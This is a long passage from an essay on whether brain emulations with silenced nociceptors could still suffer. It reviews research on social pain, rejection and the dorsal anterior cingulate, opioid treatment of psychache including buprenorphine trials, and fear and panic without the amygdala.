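Participants' descriptions of the former-partner trials fit the idea that heartbreak is more than a kind of pain. About 10 percent of their negative emotion words were pain words such as "hurt" and "painful", compared with 40 percent for sadness and 23 percent for anger. Of the participants, 23 percent used a pain word and 97 percent used a word for anger.

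The experiment still cannot rule out shared neurons. Different voxel patterns imply that the underlying populations of neurons behave differently, but some neurons could belong to both. Recording from single neurons would be a better test, and an emulation would, in principle, make this easy. For now, the Woo experiment is the stronger of the two on break-ups. Kross and Wager changed their minds about data they had previously interpreted as evidence for sharing, and the team checked that the 20 extra participants did not explain the change.

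### What activity in the cingulate tells us

In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) defended the link between that region and pain using Neurosynth, an automated database of more than 10,000 fMRI studies. They argued that most claims about what a brain region does rest on forward inference, which means testing whether a task activates the region. They wanted to make the reverse inference, from activity in the region to what the person was probably experiencing. They concluded that pain was the best interpretation of activity there, rather than conflict between responses, deliberate control or the detection of important events.

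Reverse inference depends heavily on base rates. Suppose a database holds 1,000 studies, 50 of them about pain, and the region is active in 40 of the pain studies and 190 of the other 950. The region is then active in 80 percent of the pain studies and 20 percent of the others. But only 40 of the 230 studies that found activity there, or about 17 percent, were about pain, so a study that found activity there was probably about something else. If we instead treat pain and everything else as equally likely at the start, the same rates give an 80 percent probability of pain.

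Both sides in the real dispute could point to such numbers. Wager and colleagues replied in 2016 after sorting the studies by hand, using their titles and abstracts. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* gives their results. When a study found activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, the probability that it involved pain was 12 percent, against 19 percent for attention, 12 percent each for memory and emotion, and 8 percent for language. In *Still not selective* (2015), Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, argued that nothing about it supported the disputed paper's main conclusions. Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Wager et al*, answered that the comparison needed "fair priors", meaning starting probabilities that don't favour a topic because more people have studied it.

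The point about the priors is fair, since the number of attention studies in a database depends partly on what scientists find interesting. But even with equal priors, a region can respond more reliably to pain than to anything else and still have many other functions. A programmer who disabled it in an emulation would remove all of those functions, whichever side is right about the statistics.

The theory of social pain also requires the dorsal anterior cingulate to respond to exclusion as well as to injury. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021), in *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network*, found little sign that it does. They pooled 53 Cyberball studies with 1,817 participants and looked for brain regions where the reported peaks of activity clustered more than expected by chance. The dorsal anterior cingulate was not one of them, even when they relaxed the statistical threshold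 or included only the 20 studies in which exclusion clearly made people more distressed.

A lower part of the anterior cingulate did appear, along with the posterior cingulate, parts of the frontal lobes, the rear of the insula and a visual area at the back of the brain. Several of these regions belong to the default network, which is active when people remember their own past or think about what others have in mind. This is roughly what one would expect in someone wondering why the other players have stopped throwing them the ball.

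Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng suspect that the small early studies created a bias. Some later researchers examined and reported only the dorsal anterior cingulate, and others attributed activity elsewhere to it. Of 14 studies that reported activity in the region, six had no peak inside its boundaries on a standard atlas.

This meta-analysis is much better evidence about Cyberball than a single experiment with 13 students. It is weaker evidence about severe rejection, because an earlier meta-analysis found that Cyberball activates the dorsal anterior cingulate less than other rejection tasks do. The newer meta-analysis also found reliable activity in part of the pain matrix, the rear of the insula, which Kross and colleagues had singled out.

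### Paracetamol and bereavement

Nathan DeWall and colleagues reported in 2010 that paracetamol (acetaminophen) reduced social pain. Such an effect would seem to be good evidence that heartbreak is a form of pain, but later results have been less consistent. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng list DeWall's team among the researchers who chose the dorsal anterior cingulate in advance as a region to examine.

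Even if paracetamol reliably eased heartbreak, this would not show that heartbreak and physical pain are the same. Woo and colleagues suggest that the drug may act on chemical systems that affect unpleasant states in general, such as the serotonin system. Alcohol, similarly, can ease both back pain and distress over a divorce, though the two are different. Woo and colleagues reason in a similar way about the body's own opioids, which respond to many kinds of stress. Paracetamol also reaches the brain, so its effects on heartbreak cannot show that heartbreak depends on nociceptors.

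Imaging of bereaved people has so far done little to settle the matter. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng cite studies led by Harald Gündel in 2003 and Mary-Frances O'Connor in 2008 among those finding activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate during tasks other than the ball game Cyberball. This is consistent with grief engaging the region more strongly than the game does, but activity there is as ambiguous in bereaved people as in anyone else.

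Grief may also differ from exclusion in important ways. *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts* (2025) distinguishes exclusion, such as being ignored or bullied, from separation, which includes romantic break-ups and the death of someone close. By this division, the experiments with former partners are closer to grief than Cyberball is. They are still an imperfect guide to it, because a former partner chose to leave and is still alive, and may live nearby.

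### Why the overlap matters only for affect removal

In each of these experiments, the distress begins with something the person sees or remembers. A Cyberball player watches two figures on a screen pass a ball to each other. Another participant looks at a photograph of a former partner and remembers the break-up. A mourner may not need even a photograph to feel grief, since they can lie in a dark, quiet room and think of the person who died.

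Woo and colleagues mention in passing that some difference between pain and rejection is trivial, because people sense heat through touch and see a photograph. The difference is trivial for their question, which was whether the feelings themselves are alike, but it is central to input removal. Silencing the nociceptors blocks signals from damaged tissue but leaves the routes from the eyes, the ears and memory open.

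This holds whether or not the two kinds of distress share a substrate. If a smoke detector and a button by the door ring the same bell in a building, disconnecting the detector does not stop the button from working. The button would also still work if it had its own bell. Eisenberger's phrase about "borrowing the pain signal" refers to a signal that arises within the brain. Her theory does not require rejection to make nerve endings in the skin fire.

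Input removal might still change social distress indirectly. Woo and colleagues accept that pain and rejection can influence each other, and they mention that pain disorders are more common after emotional trauma. Someone in constant pain may be lonelier because it is harder to see friends, so ending the pain could reduce the loneliness. But this would address only one cause, and the person would still be able to feel lonely, much as Paul still seems able to grieve.

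The overlap does matter for affect removal. If the same neurons make both a burn and a bereavement unpleasant, disabling them would dull both. If Woo and colleagues are right that the brain represents the two separately, a precise intervention on pain would not affect grief. A cruder one that disabled the whole dorsal anterior cingulate might weaken some social distress, along with the region's other functions. It might also leave that distress intact, because exclusion more reliably activated a lower part of the cingulate in the Cyberball meta-analysis.

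The evidence favours largely separate representations of physical and social pain, so a programmer should not count on removing pain affect to remove grief as well. Some people would be glad to keep their grief. A father, for example, would probably not want his emulation to be indifferent to his daughter's death.

### A widow and a monkey, both emulated

Suppose researchers record a woman's brain six weeks after her husband's death and run a faithful emulation of it in a virtual copy of her home, with every nociceptor held at zero. The arthritis in her hands no longer hurts. But when she takes two cups from the kitchen cupboard, she sees the second one, remembers that nobody will drink from it, and grieves. Her grief arises through vision, recognition and memory, and none of these steps involves nociceptors.

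Memory prolongs this kind of suffering. *On the relationship between the social brain, social connectedness, and wellbeing* notes the suggestion that social pain lasts longer than physical pain and is easier to re-experience. The widow can remember breaking her wrist as a girl without her wrist hurting, but remembering the call from the hospital may upset her almost as much as the call did.

Emulation could prolong her grief. If the researchers restart the emulation from the same recording each morning, she will be six weeks bereaved every day, and her grief will never have time to ease. Freezing the connections between her neurons would have a similar effect if people come to terms with a death partly by learning to live without the person. But freezing them is also a way to stop the brain reorganising after it loses its pain input, so protecting her from phantom pain this way might prolong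 her grief. The researchers could also delete her memories of her husband, but the result would no longer be a faithful emulation of her, and she might well have refused if they had asked.

Suppose the researchers instead emulate a squirrel monkey and run it alone. Squirrel monkeys live in groups, and one that is separated from the others gives a separation cry that helps restore contact. The emulated monkey has no nociceptor input, but it also doesn't see, hear or smell any other monkeys. If the emulation is faithful, it will give the separation cry and get no reply.

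Affect removal might stop an animal's separation cries without stopping its distress. Eisenberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing cingulate cortex from squirrel monkeys eliminated their spontaneous separation cries. The monkeys may no longer have minded being alone, or they may only have lost the urge or the ability to call. *The optimal calibration hypothesis* includes several regions deep beneath the cortex, conserved across mammals, in the network for social pain. If those regions can produce distress without the cingulate, disabling the cingulate in an emulated monkey would leave it quieter but still distressed, and the distress would be harder to detect.

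The more direct remedy is to provide company. The researchers could run several emulated monkeys in the same virtual enclosure, or add simpler simulated ones. People, at least, seem to respond socially to partners they know to be artificial. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* notes that exclusion from Cyberball has the same effects when players know that a computer controls the other figures. That evidence concerns rejection, however, and doesn't show whether a crude simulated companion would comfort a person or a monkey. A second full emulation is more likely to help, but it would roughly double the computing cost.

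## Mental pain and its treatment with opioids

Some people are in unbearable distress even among family and friends. In 1993 Edwin Shneidman, an American psychologist who studied suicide, called this state "psychache". According to *Projective Technique Testing Approach to the Understanding of Psychological Pain*, he described it as an acute mixture of feelings such as shame, loneliness, despair and dread. He concluded that people turn to suicide when psychache exceeds what they can tolerate and death seems the only escape. This account of suicide is probably too simple, and most people who have suicidal thoughts never die by suicide. But few would deny that psychache exists, or that it is among the worst things a person can feel.

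Psychache does not begin in nociceptors, so removing their input would not prevent it. Opioids are more promising because they act inside the brain as well as on incoming signals. If they relieve mental pain in people, simulated opioids might protect an emulation from some of the suffering that remains after input is removed. Such relief would not prove that mental pain is a kind of pain.

### Measuring psychache

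The most widely used measure is the Psychache Scale, which Ronald Holden and colleagues published in 2001. Nine of its 13 statements cover how often a person feels psychological pain, and the other four cover how well they can bear it. *Psychological pain and suicidal behavior*, a review, points out that the scale sets no time frame, so it is poorly suited to tracking someone from week to week, as a drug trial must.

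Israel Orbach and Mario Mikulincer's scale is longer, with 44 statements in nine groups. These include emptiness, confusion, loss of control, estrangement from oneself and the sense that nothing can be put right. One group concerns a "wound" to the person's self-regard, but the others have little in common with the pain of a burn or a broken wrist. The standard definition of pain would cover psychache only if it resembled the experience of an injury. Psychache may feel as bad as an injury, but people who have it seem to describe a rather different experience.

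Researchers also disagree about how much psychache differs from depression. *The specificity of mental pain in borderline personality disorder* explains that Orbach considered psychache a separate experience, more lasting than a passing mood and tied to how people see themselves over time. But the two often occur together, and *The Development of a Multidimensional Inventory for the Assessment of Mental Pain* treats the Psychache Scale's links with depression and hopelessness as evidence that the scale is valid.

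The main argument for separating psychache from depression is that psychache seems to predict suicidal thoughts better. *Measuring unbearable psychache in suicide risk* cites a two-year study of students in which psychache was the only significant predictor, though *Mental Pain Surrounding Suicidal Behaviour* lists that study as having just 41 students. Larger surveys have also linked suicidality more closely to mental pain than to depression. But a psychache scale might predict better because it measures the same distress more precisely, or because its statements are closer to suicidal thoughts. Psychache and depression probably overlap heavily without being identical.

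### Morphine and the cries of young animals

The idea of treating mental pain with opioids owes much to research on young animals. After scientists discovered in the early 1970s that the brain makes its own opioids, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp began to study whether these chemicals control the distress of an infant separated from its mother. *Emotional pain in non-human mammals*, a 2026 review, reports that low doses of morphine cut the distress calls of infant guinea pigs left alone to about 6 percent of the usual number, while the opioid blocker naloxone increased the calls by 52 percent.

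Yovell, Bar and colleagues (2016) write in *Ultra-Low-Dose Buprenorphine as a Time-Limited Treatment for Severe Suicidal Ideation* that opioids have reduced separation distress in every species tested, at doses too low to sedate. The low doses matter because a heavily sedated guinea pig would also stop calling when separated. One effective dose of morphine was less than half the dose that relieves pain.

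Research on play is further evidence against sedation as the explanation. Panksepp's group found that low doses of morphine made young rats play more and naloxone made them play less. In pairs matched for weight, sex and experience, the pup given morphine won play fights against the pup given naloxone. *Jaak Panksepp's primary emotions are associated with Diener's global life satisfaction* describes his interpretation that a little morphine produces a feeling of "social comfort". An infant that already has this feeling has less reason to call for its mother.

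### Opioid release during rejection

In people, researchers can estimate opioid release with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a small amount of a radioactive tracer that binds to mu-opioid receptors. Opioids released by the brain occupy some of these receptors, leaving fewer for the tracer, so a weaker signal suggests that the brain has released more opioids.

Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2013), in *Response of the μ-opioid system to social rejection and acceptance*, used this method on 18 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer chose people they found attractive and thought likely to return their interest, then was told in the scanner whether those people liked them. During rejection, the tracer signal fell in regions including the amygdala and the ventral striatum, a deep brain area involved in motivation and reward. *The opioid system in depression* compares this pattern to the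 response to physical pain. *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation* reports that volunteers with more opioid activity felt less sad and rejected, which suggests that the opioids may have reduced their distress.

The experiment was small, and a correlation cannot show that the opioids caused the milder reaction. The Depression Center's *Brain may ease pain of social rejection* reports that opioid release also increased in some regions when the volunteers learned that someone liked them, so the release is a poor sign of pain. The team's follow-up study, *It still hurts* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2015), found that people with major depression released less opioid during rejection than healthy volunteers did. Depressed people may have less of this natural protection, and a drug might supply some of what is missing.

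### Very low doses of buprenorphine

Yovell and colleagues tested such a drug on people with severe suicidal thoughts. Between 2010 and 2013, they screened 265 patients at four centres in Israel and randomly assigned 57 to buprenorphine and 31 to placebo. Neither the patients nor the study staff knew who was taking buprenorphine. Almost two thirds of the patients had attempted suicide before. More than half had borderline personality disorder, which often makes people extremely sensitive to rejection. All the patients continued their existing treatment.

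Buprenorphine activates the mu-opioid receptor, though less fully than morphine does. It also blocks the kappa-opioid receptor, whose activation tends to make people feel worse. The patients dissolved lozenges under the tongue, starting at 0.1 or 0.2 milligrams a day, which the psychiatrists could gradually raise to 0.8. The average final dose was 0.44 milligrams a day, far below the doses doctors use for opioid dependence. Treatment lasted four weeks, about as long as an antidepressant takes to work, partly because a longer course would have increased the risk of dependence.

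The main measure was the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation, a questionnaire with a maximum score of 38. Both groups began at about 20. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 7.1 points more with buprenorphine than with placebo (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 12.0). *Buprenorphine as a Treatment for Major Depression and Opioid Use Disorder* reports average falls of around 9.5 points with buprenorphine and 2 with placebo. This is a large difference, but most patients on the drug remained suicidal.

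The evidence that mental pain itself improved is weaker. Yovell and colleagues measured it with one questionnaire statement, that dying would be less painful than going on living as things were. Agreement fell more in the buprenorphine group. Depression and hopelessness also fell more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The main analysis included only 62 of the 88 patients, because the other 26 dropped out during the first week. The dropout rate was almost the same in both groups, which makes it less likely that dropout created the effect. Side effects are a bigger worry, because many patients could have guessed from them what they were taking, and patients scored their own questionnaires. Nausea affected 37 percent of the buprenorphine group and 13 percent of the placebo group, and fatigue affected 49 and 23 percent. Yovell also stood to earn royalties from a patent application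 for this use of the drug.

Buprenorphine might have helped by relieving physical pain. A letter to the journal, *Effects of Ultra-Low-Dose Buprenorphine on Suicidal Ideation Confounded by Physical Pain Relief?*, objected that the researchers had not controlled for physical pain. The researchers considered their doses too low to relieve it, but the anonymous blogger Neurocritic (2016), in *The prescription*, cited a source that puts the painkilling range at 0.1 to 8 milligrams, which would include every dose in the trial. The single statement about mental pain can't settle this, because someone with agonising back pain might agree with it too.

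### Buprenorphine with samidorphan for depression

The drug company Alkermes tried to turn buprenorphine into an antidepressant by combining it with samidorphan, which blocks the mu-opioid receptor and was meant to prevent abuse and dependence. *Opioid system modulation with buprenorphine/samidorphan combination for major depressive disorder* (Fava, Thase and colleagues, 2018) reports two late-stage trials, FORWARD-4 with 385 patients and FORWARD-5 with 407. The patients' depression had not responded well enough to an antidepressant, which they kept taking.

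Many depressed people improve on placebo, which can hide a drug's effect. Both trials therefore had two stages. In the five-week first stage, most patients took placebo. The researchers then randomly assigned the placebo patients who had not improved to the drug or placebo for another six weeks, and averaged the results of the two stages.

Patients began with an average score of about 32 on a 60-point depression scale. In FORWARD-4, the higher dose lowered scores by 1.8 points more than placebo at week five, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Having seen how much these results fluctuated, the researchers switched to an average over several weeks for FORWARD-5, before seeing its data. The difference on that measure was 1.9 points and significant, but the difference at the end of treatment alone was not significant. Another trial of the same dose found almost no difference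 from placebo.

Fava and colleagues pooled FORWARD-4 and FORWARD-5 and found an effect size of 0.22 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient on the drug would improve more than a randomly chosen patient on placebo about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a drug with no effect. They note that other antidepressants have effects of similar size.

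BioCentury's *FDA reviewers question efficacy, abuse liability of Alkermes antidepressant* (2018) reports that staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubted the efficacy analyses and whether it was safe to treat depression with opioids at all. In November 2018, the agency's outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that Alkermes had not provided substantial evidence of efficacy, and 21 to 2 that the balance of benefit and risk did not support approval (Psychiatric News, *FDA Advisory Committees Reject Opioid-Based Depression Drug*). In February 2019, the FDA declined to approve the combination and asked for more clinical data (Alkermes, 2019).

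This result is disappointing for opioids as antidepressants, but it is a weak test of whether they relieve mental pain. Samidorphan blocks the receptor that Panksepp's theory depends on, and the trials measured depression rather than mental pain. Fewer patients had suicidal thoughts on the drug than on placebo, though the trials excluded anyone at imminent risk of suicide.

### Ketamine followed by buprenorphine

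A Stanford University trial from May 2026 was closer to Yovell's. The anaesthetic ketamine can reduce suicidal thoughts within hours, but the effect starts to fade after about a week. In 2018, Stanford researchers found that the opioid blocker naltrexone inhibits ketamine's antidepressant effect, which suggests that ketamine works partly through the opioid system. They therefore tried to prolong ketamine's benefits with buprenorphine (Bai, 2026, *Drug combo is the first to prolong ketamine’s antisuicide effects*).

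BBRF's *Following Ketamine with Daily Buprenorphine for 1 Month Led to Continued Declines* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 people with depression and suicidal thoughts received one infusion of ketamine. Two days later, they began four weeks of low-dose buprenorphine or placebo. The results cover the 45 who completed at least a week of this second treatment. Their average score for suicidal thoughts fell from 15 to about 6 after the ketamine. By the end of the four weeks, it was 3.6 with buprenorphine and 8.7 with placebo. Buprenorphine did not significantly improve depression beyond what ketamine had done.

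The trial was small, and the researchers did not assess what patients expected from treatment. Psychiatric News' *AJP* (2026) points out that people whose symptoms returned may have assumed they were on placebo, which could have made them feel worse. Even so, two trials by separate groups now suggest that low-dose buprenorphine reduces suicidal thoughts for a few weeks, and in both it had a clearer effect on these thoughts than on depression. One would expect this pattern if the drug relieved psychache, but suicidal thoughts can also decrease for other reasons.

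Ahmadi, Jahromi and Ehsaei (2018), in *The effectiveness of different singly administered high doses of buprenorphine*, studied 51 suicidal, opioid-dependent men in a trial in Iran. The results are harder to interpret because buprenorphine relieves opioid withdrawal, so any improvement could have come from that.

### Why relief does not make it pain

As with paracetamol and heartbreak, relief by a painkiller does not show that mental pain is a kind of pain, because opioids also relieve symptoms other than pain. Codeine suppresses coughs, loperamide stops diarrhoea, and morphine can ease breathlessness.

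Opioids could reduce suicidal thoughts without acting on anything like pain. They can make people drowsy, and a drowsy patient may brood less. They can also calm anxiety. And they are rewarding. Animals readily give themselves morphine, and in an experiment described in *Opioidergic tuning of social attachment*, morphine made people rate faces of the opposite sex as more attractive. *Why Do Birds Flock?* notes that rats on such drugs spend less time near other rats, perhaps because the drug replaces the reward or relief they would otherwise get from company.

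*The jeong and haan of Vincent van Gogh* reports that isolated guinea pigs call more when given naloxone, which blocks opioids, and that people given naltrexone, another opioid blocker, feel more disconnected from others. Drowsiness is an unlikely explanation, since these people received a blocker instead of an opioid. Naltrexone may only make company less enjoyable for them. An isolated guinea pig has no company to enjoy, so its extra calls suggest that the brain's own opioids normally restrain the distress itself. This is good evidence that opioids help control separation distress, but a brain can use one chemical to control two different states.

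A better trial would compare buprenorphine with a non-opioid that causes similar drowsiness, and would measure psychache and bodily pain separately every week. For an emulation, how the drug relieves psychache matters more than whether psychache counts as pain. The emulation would be less alert if the relief came from sedation, and might lose interest in company, as the rats seem to have done, if it came from reward.

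### Tolerance and withdrawal

Whatever the mechanism, constant dosing may stop working because cells adapt to daily opioid exposure. Some of their receptors stop responding, and the cells increase the internal signals that the drug suppresses. The same dose then has less effect, which is called tolerance. When the drug is stopped, it no longer suppresses the increased signals, and the person may become anxious, restless and miserable.

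Withdrawal can therefore cause the kind of distress that the opioid was supposed to relieve. In *Pharmacological Prevention of Neonatal Opioid Withdrawal in a Pregnant Guinea Pig Model*, newborn guinea pigs exposed to opioids before birth gave distress calls about 4 decibels louder than those of unexposed newborns. The paper compares this difference to how much louder piglets call when farmers castrate them without an anaesthetic.

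The human trials were too short to show much about tolerance. Yovell's patients stopped treatment after four weeks and reported no withdrawal a week later, though symptoms might have come and gone in between. In the Stanford trial, the average score for suicidal thoughts rose from 3.6 to 5.2 in the two weeks after treatment ended. This modest rise may only mean that the benefit was fading.

The longest study, *Results from a long-term open-label extension study of adjunctive buprenorphine/samidorphan combination*, followed 1,485 patients for up to a year. Improvements in mood lasted, and few patients had withdrawal symptoms when they stopped treatment. But only half completed the study, it had no placebo group, and samidorphan was included to block much of the mu-opioid activity that causes dependence. There is no good evidence yet that an opioid can relieve mental pain for years.

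### Simulated opioids

A simulated opioid would have some advantages over a lozenge. A programmer could activate mu-opioid receptors in the amygdala, for example, without affecting those that slow breathing or contribute to itch and nausea. The programmer could also keep each receptor's response from weakening. This might prevent some tolerance, but the rest of the circuit could still adapt, and the emulation would be a less faithful copy of the original brain.

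All of this requires a model that includes the receptors and their effects. When an opioid binds to a mu-opioid receptor, it starts a chain of reactions inside the cell. Potassium flows out, which makes the cell harder to excite, and less calcium enters its endings, so it releases less transmitter. A wiring diagram doesn't include the receptors or these reactions, and the Berkeley fly model has no receptors for a simulated opioid to act on. PET scans can map mu-opioid receptors in a living person, but each measurement covers a few millimetres of tissue containing a huge number of cells. Researchers would need a cell-by-cell map of the receptors and experiments showing what each type of cell does when an opioid reaches it.

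An emulation built from wiring alone would also lack the brain's own opioids. The nearest comparison may be a guinea pig given naloxone, which makes isolation harder to bear. The comparison is loose, because naloxone acts on an otherwise normal brain, while a model without receptors would be abnormal in many other ways. But it suggests that deleting the opioid system along with the rest of the "pain system" could make an emulation's loneliness worse.

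Emulating people who already take opioids could also cause withdrawal. If researchers faithfully emulated a woman who takes methadone every day, her simulated cells would keep their adaptations to the drug. Unless the researchers also simulated the methadone, she would soon become anxious and restless, and silencing her nociceptors would do little to relieve these symptoms.

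## Fear and panic

Some fears are learned from pain. A child who has burned a hand fears the stove, and psychologists have long taught rats to fear a tone by following it with an electric shock. But people also fear suffocation and death, and a mouse will freeze at a shadow that has never harmed it. An emulation that had never been hurt might therefore still feel fear. Some of the best evidence about the origins of fear comes from a woman who has very little of it.

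### Patient S.M.

S.M., as researchers call her, has Urbach-Wiethe disease, an extremely rare condition that has badly damaged the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Her intelligence, memory and perception are normal. In 2011, when she was 44, *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, by Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues, described the researchers' attempts to frighten her.

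S.M. had said for years that she hated snakes and spiders. But in an exotic pet shop she held a snake for more than three minutes and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they might bite. In a haunted house, she led a group of strangers down the dark corridors and alarmed an actor in a monster costume by poking the costume's head, and her fear rating stayed at zero. Ten frightening film clips also caused her little fear, though she remarked that most people would find them scary.

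For three months, she also rated her feelings three times a day on a portable device. Out of 50 emotion words, she consistently gave six the lowest possible rating: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. She often reported other basic emotions, such as sadness and anger. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she remembers being upset and angry, but not afraid. Feinstein and colleagues suspect that her fearlessness is partly why she has been in so much danger, since she keeps returning to situations she ought to avoid.

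Disabling an emulation's amygdala might therefore remove much of its fear of outside threats while leaving it able to feel grief and rage, though losing that fear would put it in somewhat more danger. Disabling the amygdala would be affect removal applied to fear. S.M. still has working nociceptors, so her case doesn't show what input removal would do.

She may also be unusual among people with amygdala damage. An earlier review, *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, mentions another patient with this damage who expresses a normal range of emotion. It also mentions infant primates with amygdala lesions that grimaced and screamed more than others during social contact.

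### One breath of carbon dioxide

Feinstein and colleagues predicted that S.M. could still feel fear if a threat arose inside her body, because it would bypass the amygdala. Two years later they published a test of this. University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes how S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage each took one deep breath of a gas containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, compared with about 0.04 percent in ordinary air. Within seconds, S.M. was crying for help. All three women gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they described the feeling as panic and said it was completely new to them.

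All three patients panicked, but only three of the 12 healthy participants did. According to the British Psychological Society, the patients felt about as much fear as these three and far more than the other nine. The researchers suggested that an intact amygdala may normally restrain panic, but the numbers give only modest support for that idea. If six of the 15 people would have panicked regardless of the state of their amygdala, there is about a 4 percent chance that all three patients would be among the six. The main conclusion does not depend on this comparison, because even one person who panics without a working amygdala shows that panic does not require it.

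Before the test, many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their hearts sped up, while the patients remained calm. The amygdala therefore seems to matter more for dreading the gas than for panicking while inhaling it. The Research Domain Criteria, a US framework for classifying mental functions, similarly list potential and acute threat separately.

The result surprised John Wemmie, the senior researcher, who had found in 2009 that the amygdala of a mouse can detect carbon dioxide directly. Carbon dioxide makes the fluid around brain cells more acidic, and certain cells respond to the change. *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* estimates that the cells that respond in the amygdala are about a tenth as sensitive as those in the retrotrapezoid nucleus, a brainstem region that helps to control breathing. The brainstem could detect the gas without the amygdala. *Chronic immobilization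 stress occludes in vivo cortical activation* describes the hypothesis that the gas triggers an alarm that evolved to warn of suffocation.

*Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* (Griez, Colasanti and colleagues, 2007) describes a double-blind experiment in which 64 healthy volunteers inhaled mixtures with 0, 9, 17.5 and 35 percent carbon dioxide. Their distress rose with the concentration, and their descriptions of what they felt matched the psychiatric definition of panic.

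Concentrated carbon dioxide can sting the nose, which has nociceptors of its own, so the panic may have involved nociceptive input. But *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* notes that healthy volunteers also became anxious and unusually watchful when they breathed 7.5 percent carbon dioxide for 20 minutes. That mixture was too dilute to sting and contained a normal amount of oxygen, so a shortage of oxygen does not explain the anxiety either.

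### Panic from a racing heart

Carbon dioxide acts on the airways, the blood vessels and the brain, so it is hard to tell which signal causes the panic. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) therefore tried isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline. It makes the heart pound and changes breathing, mainly by acting on the body outside the brain. They gave it to B.G. and A.M., identical twins aged 39 who had both panicked in the carbon dioxide experiment.

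Each twin received a very small dose of the drug, then salt water, then 4 micrograms of the drug, without knowing which was which. At the higher dose, B.G. had a panic attack and rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10. A.M. became anxious but did not panic, and rated her breathlessness zero. Four of 15 healthy women panicked at the same dose, though they were much younger than the twins, with an average age of 22.

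A second experiment may explain why the sisters differed. The twins and 16 healthy women turned a dial to show how strongly they felt their heartbeat and breathing after various doses. Most of the healthy women noticed a change at 0.5 micrograms, but the twins noticed nothing below 2. A.M.'s ratings also tracked her heart rate poorly. Perhaps she did not panic because she was less aware of what her body was doing.

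This is weaker evidence than the carbon dioxide experiment. Only one of the twins panicked, and the damage in both lies mostly in the basolateral part of the amygdala, so some of the central part may have survived. Earlier scans had found no activity there, but Khalsa and colleagues could not rule it out. They also cite a patient with damage to both amygdalae who spontaneously developed recurrent panic attacks, so such people can also panic outside the laboratory.

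A faithful emulation could panic even with no nociceptors firing if a programmer gave it the signals of a pounding heart or a rise in carbon dioxide. Disabling its amygdala might not prevent this.

### Stimulating the midbrain

Electrical stimulation of the brain can cause fear even more directly. The periaqueductal grey is a column of cells around a narrow fluid-filled channel in the midbrain. It helps to organise freezing and flight. It also helps to suppress pain, so surgeons have implanted electrodes there in people with severe chronic pain. When stimulated while awake, some of these people have reported sudden fear or an urge to escape, although nothing around them had changed.

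The sensations varied between patients and sometimes included pain, so stimulating the region does not reliably produce terror. But the reports suggest that activity deep in the brain can cause fear without any signal from the sense organs. A programmer who tried to relieve an emulation's pain by stimulating its periaqueductal grey might frighten it instead.

### Fear of shadows, and fear from a warning

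Most fear starts with the senses. A dark disc expanding on a screen overhead looks like a swooping bird, and mice freeze when they see it. The signal enters through their eyes, and nothing touches them. Mice also avoid a chemical from fox droppings. These reactions are innate, so even mice that have never met a hawk or a fox have them.

Primates can learn fear by watching others. Monkeys that grew up in the wild are terrified of snakes. Monkeys born in a laboratory take little notice of snakes until they see a wild-born monkey react with fear, and they can learn this fear without being bitten. Humans can learn fear from words alone. *Fear* (Lee, 2001) gives the example of hearing that a dog has attacked a neighbour, and reports that Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues at New York University found amygdala activity during fear that people had acquired without direct experience.

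The widow whose emulation wakes in a virtual copy of her home can also learn fear this way. With her nociceptor activity set to zero, she can still hear glass break downstairs at night. If a researcher tells her that the project's funding ends on Friday and the computers will be switched off, she may be frightened for the rest of the week. This fear would require only that she understand what she was told and want to go on existing.

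### Alarm neurons in the parabrachial nucleus

Some brainstem circuits respond to both pain and other threats. A group of neurons in the outer part of the parabrachial nucleus releases calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP), a small signalling molecule. These neurons send branches to the central amygdala and other areas, and several laboratories regard them as a general alarm.

*Encoding of danger by parabrachial CGRP neurons* (2018) reports recordings from individual neurons in mice. Most of the neurons responded to electric shock, heat, itch and a bacterial molecule that makes animals feel ill. They were also active when the mice ate unfamiliar food, were full, or heard a tone that had come before a shock. Silencing the neurons made the mice less wary of new food and less likely to freeze at the tone.

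In *A central alarm system that gates multi-sensory innate threat cues*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of threats. They recorded from 80 of the parabrachial neurons and 80 thalamic neurons that also release CGRP. Most cells in both groups responded to threats, and many responded to more than one kind. Different threats activated different combinations of cells, so the alarm signal may carry some information about the threat.

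They then silenced each group in separate mice with a toxin that stops neurons releasing their transmitters.

| Threat | Parabrachial neurons silenced | Thalamic neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock to the feet | Less freezing | Less freezing |
| Loud burst of sound | Less freezing | Less freezing |
| Expanding dark disc | No significant change | Less freezing |
| Fox odour | Avoidance abolished | No significant change |
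| Bitter water | Less avoidance | No significant change |

The parabrachial neurons responded to the disc, but the mice froze as usual without them, presumably because the thalamic route was enough to trigger freezing. Silencing only the parabrachial neurons in an emulated mouse would therefore not remove its fear of shadows.

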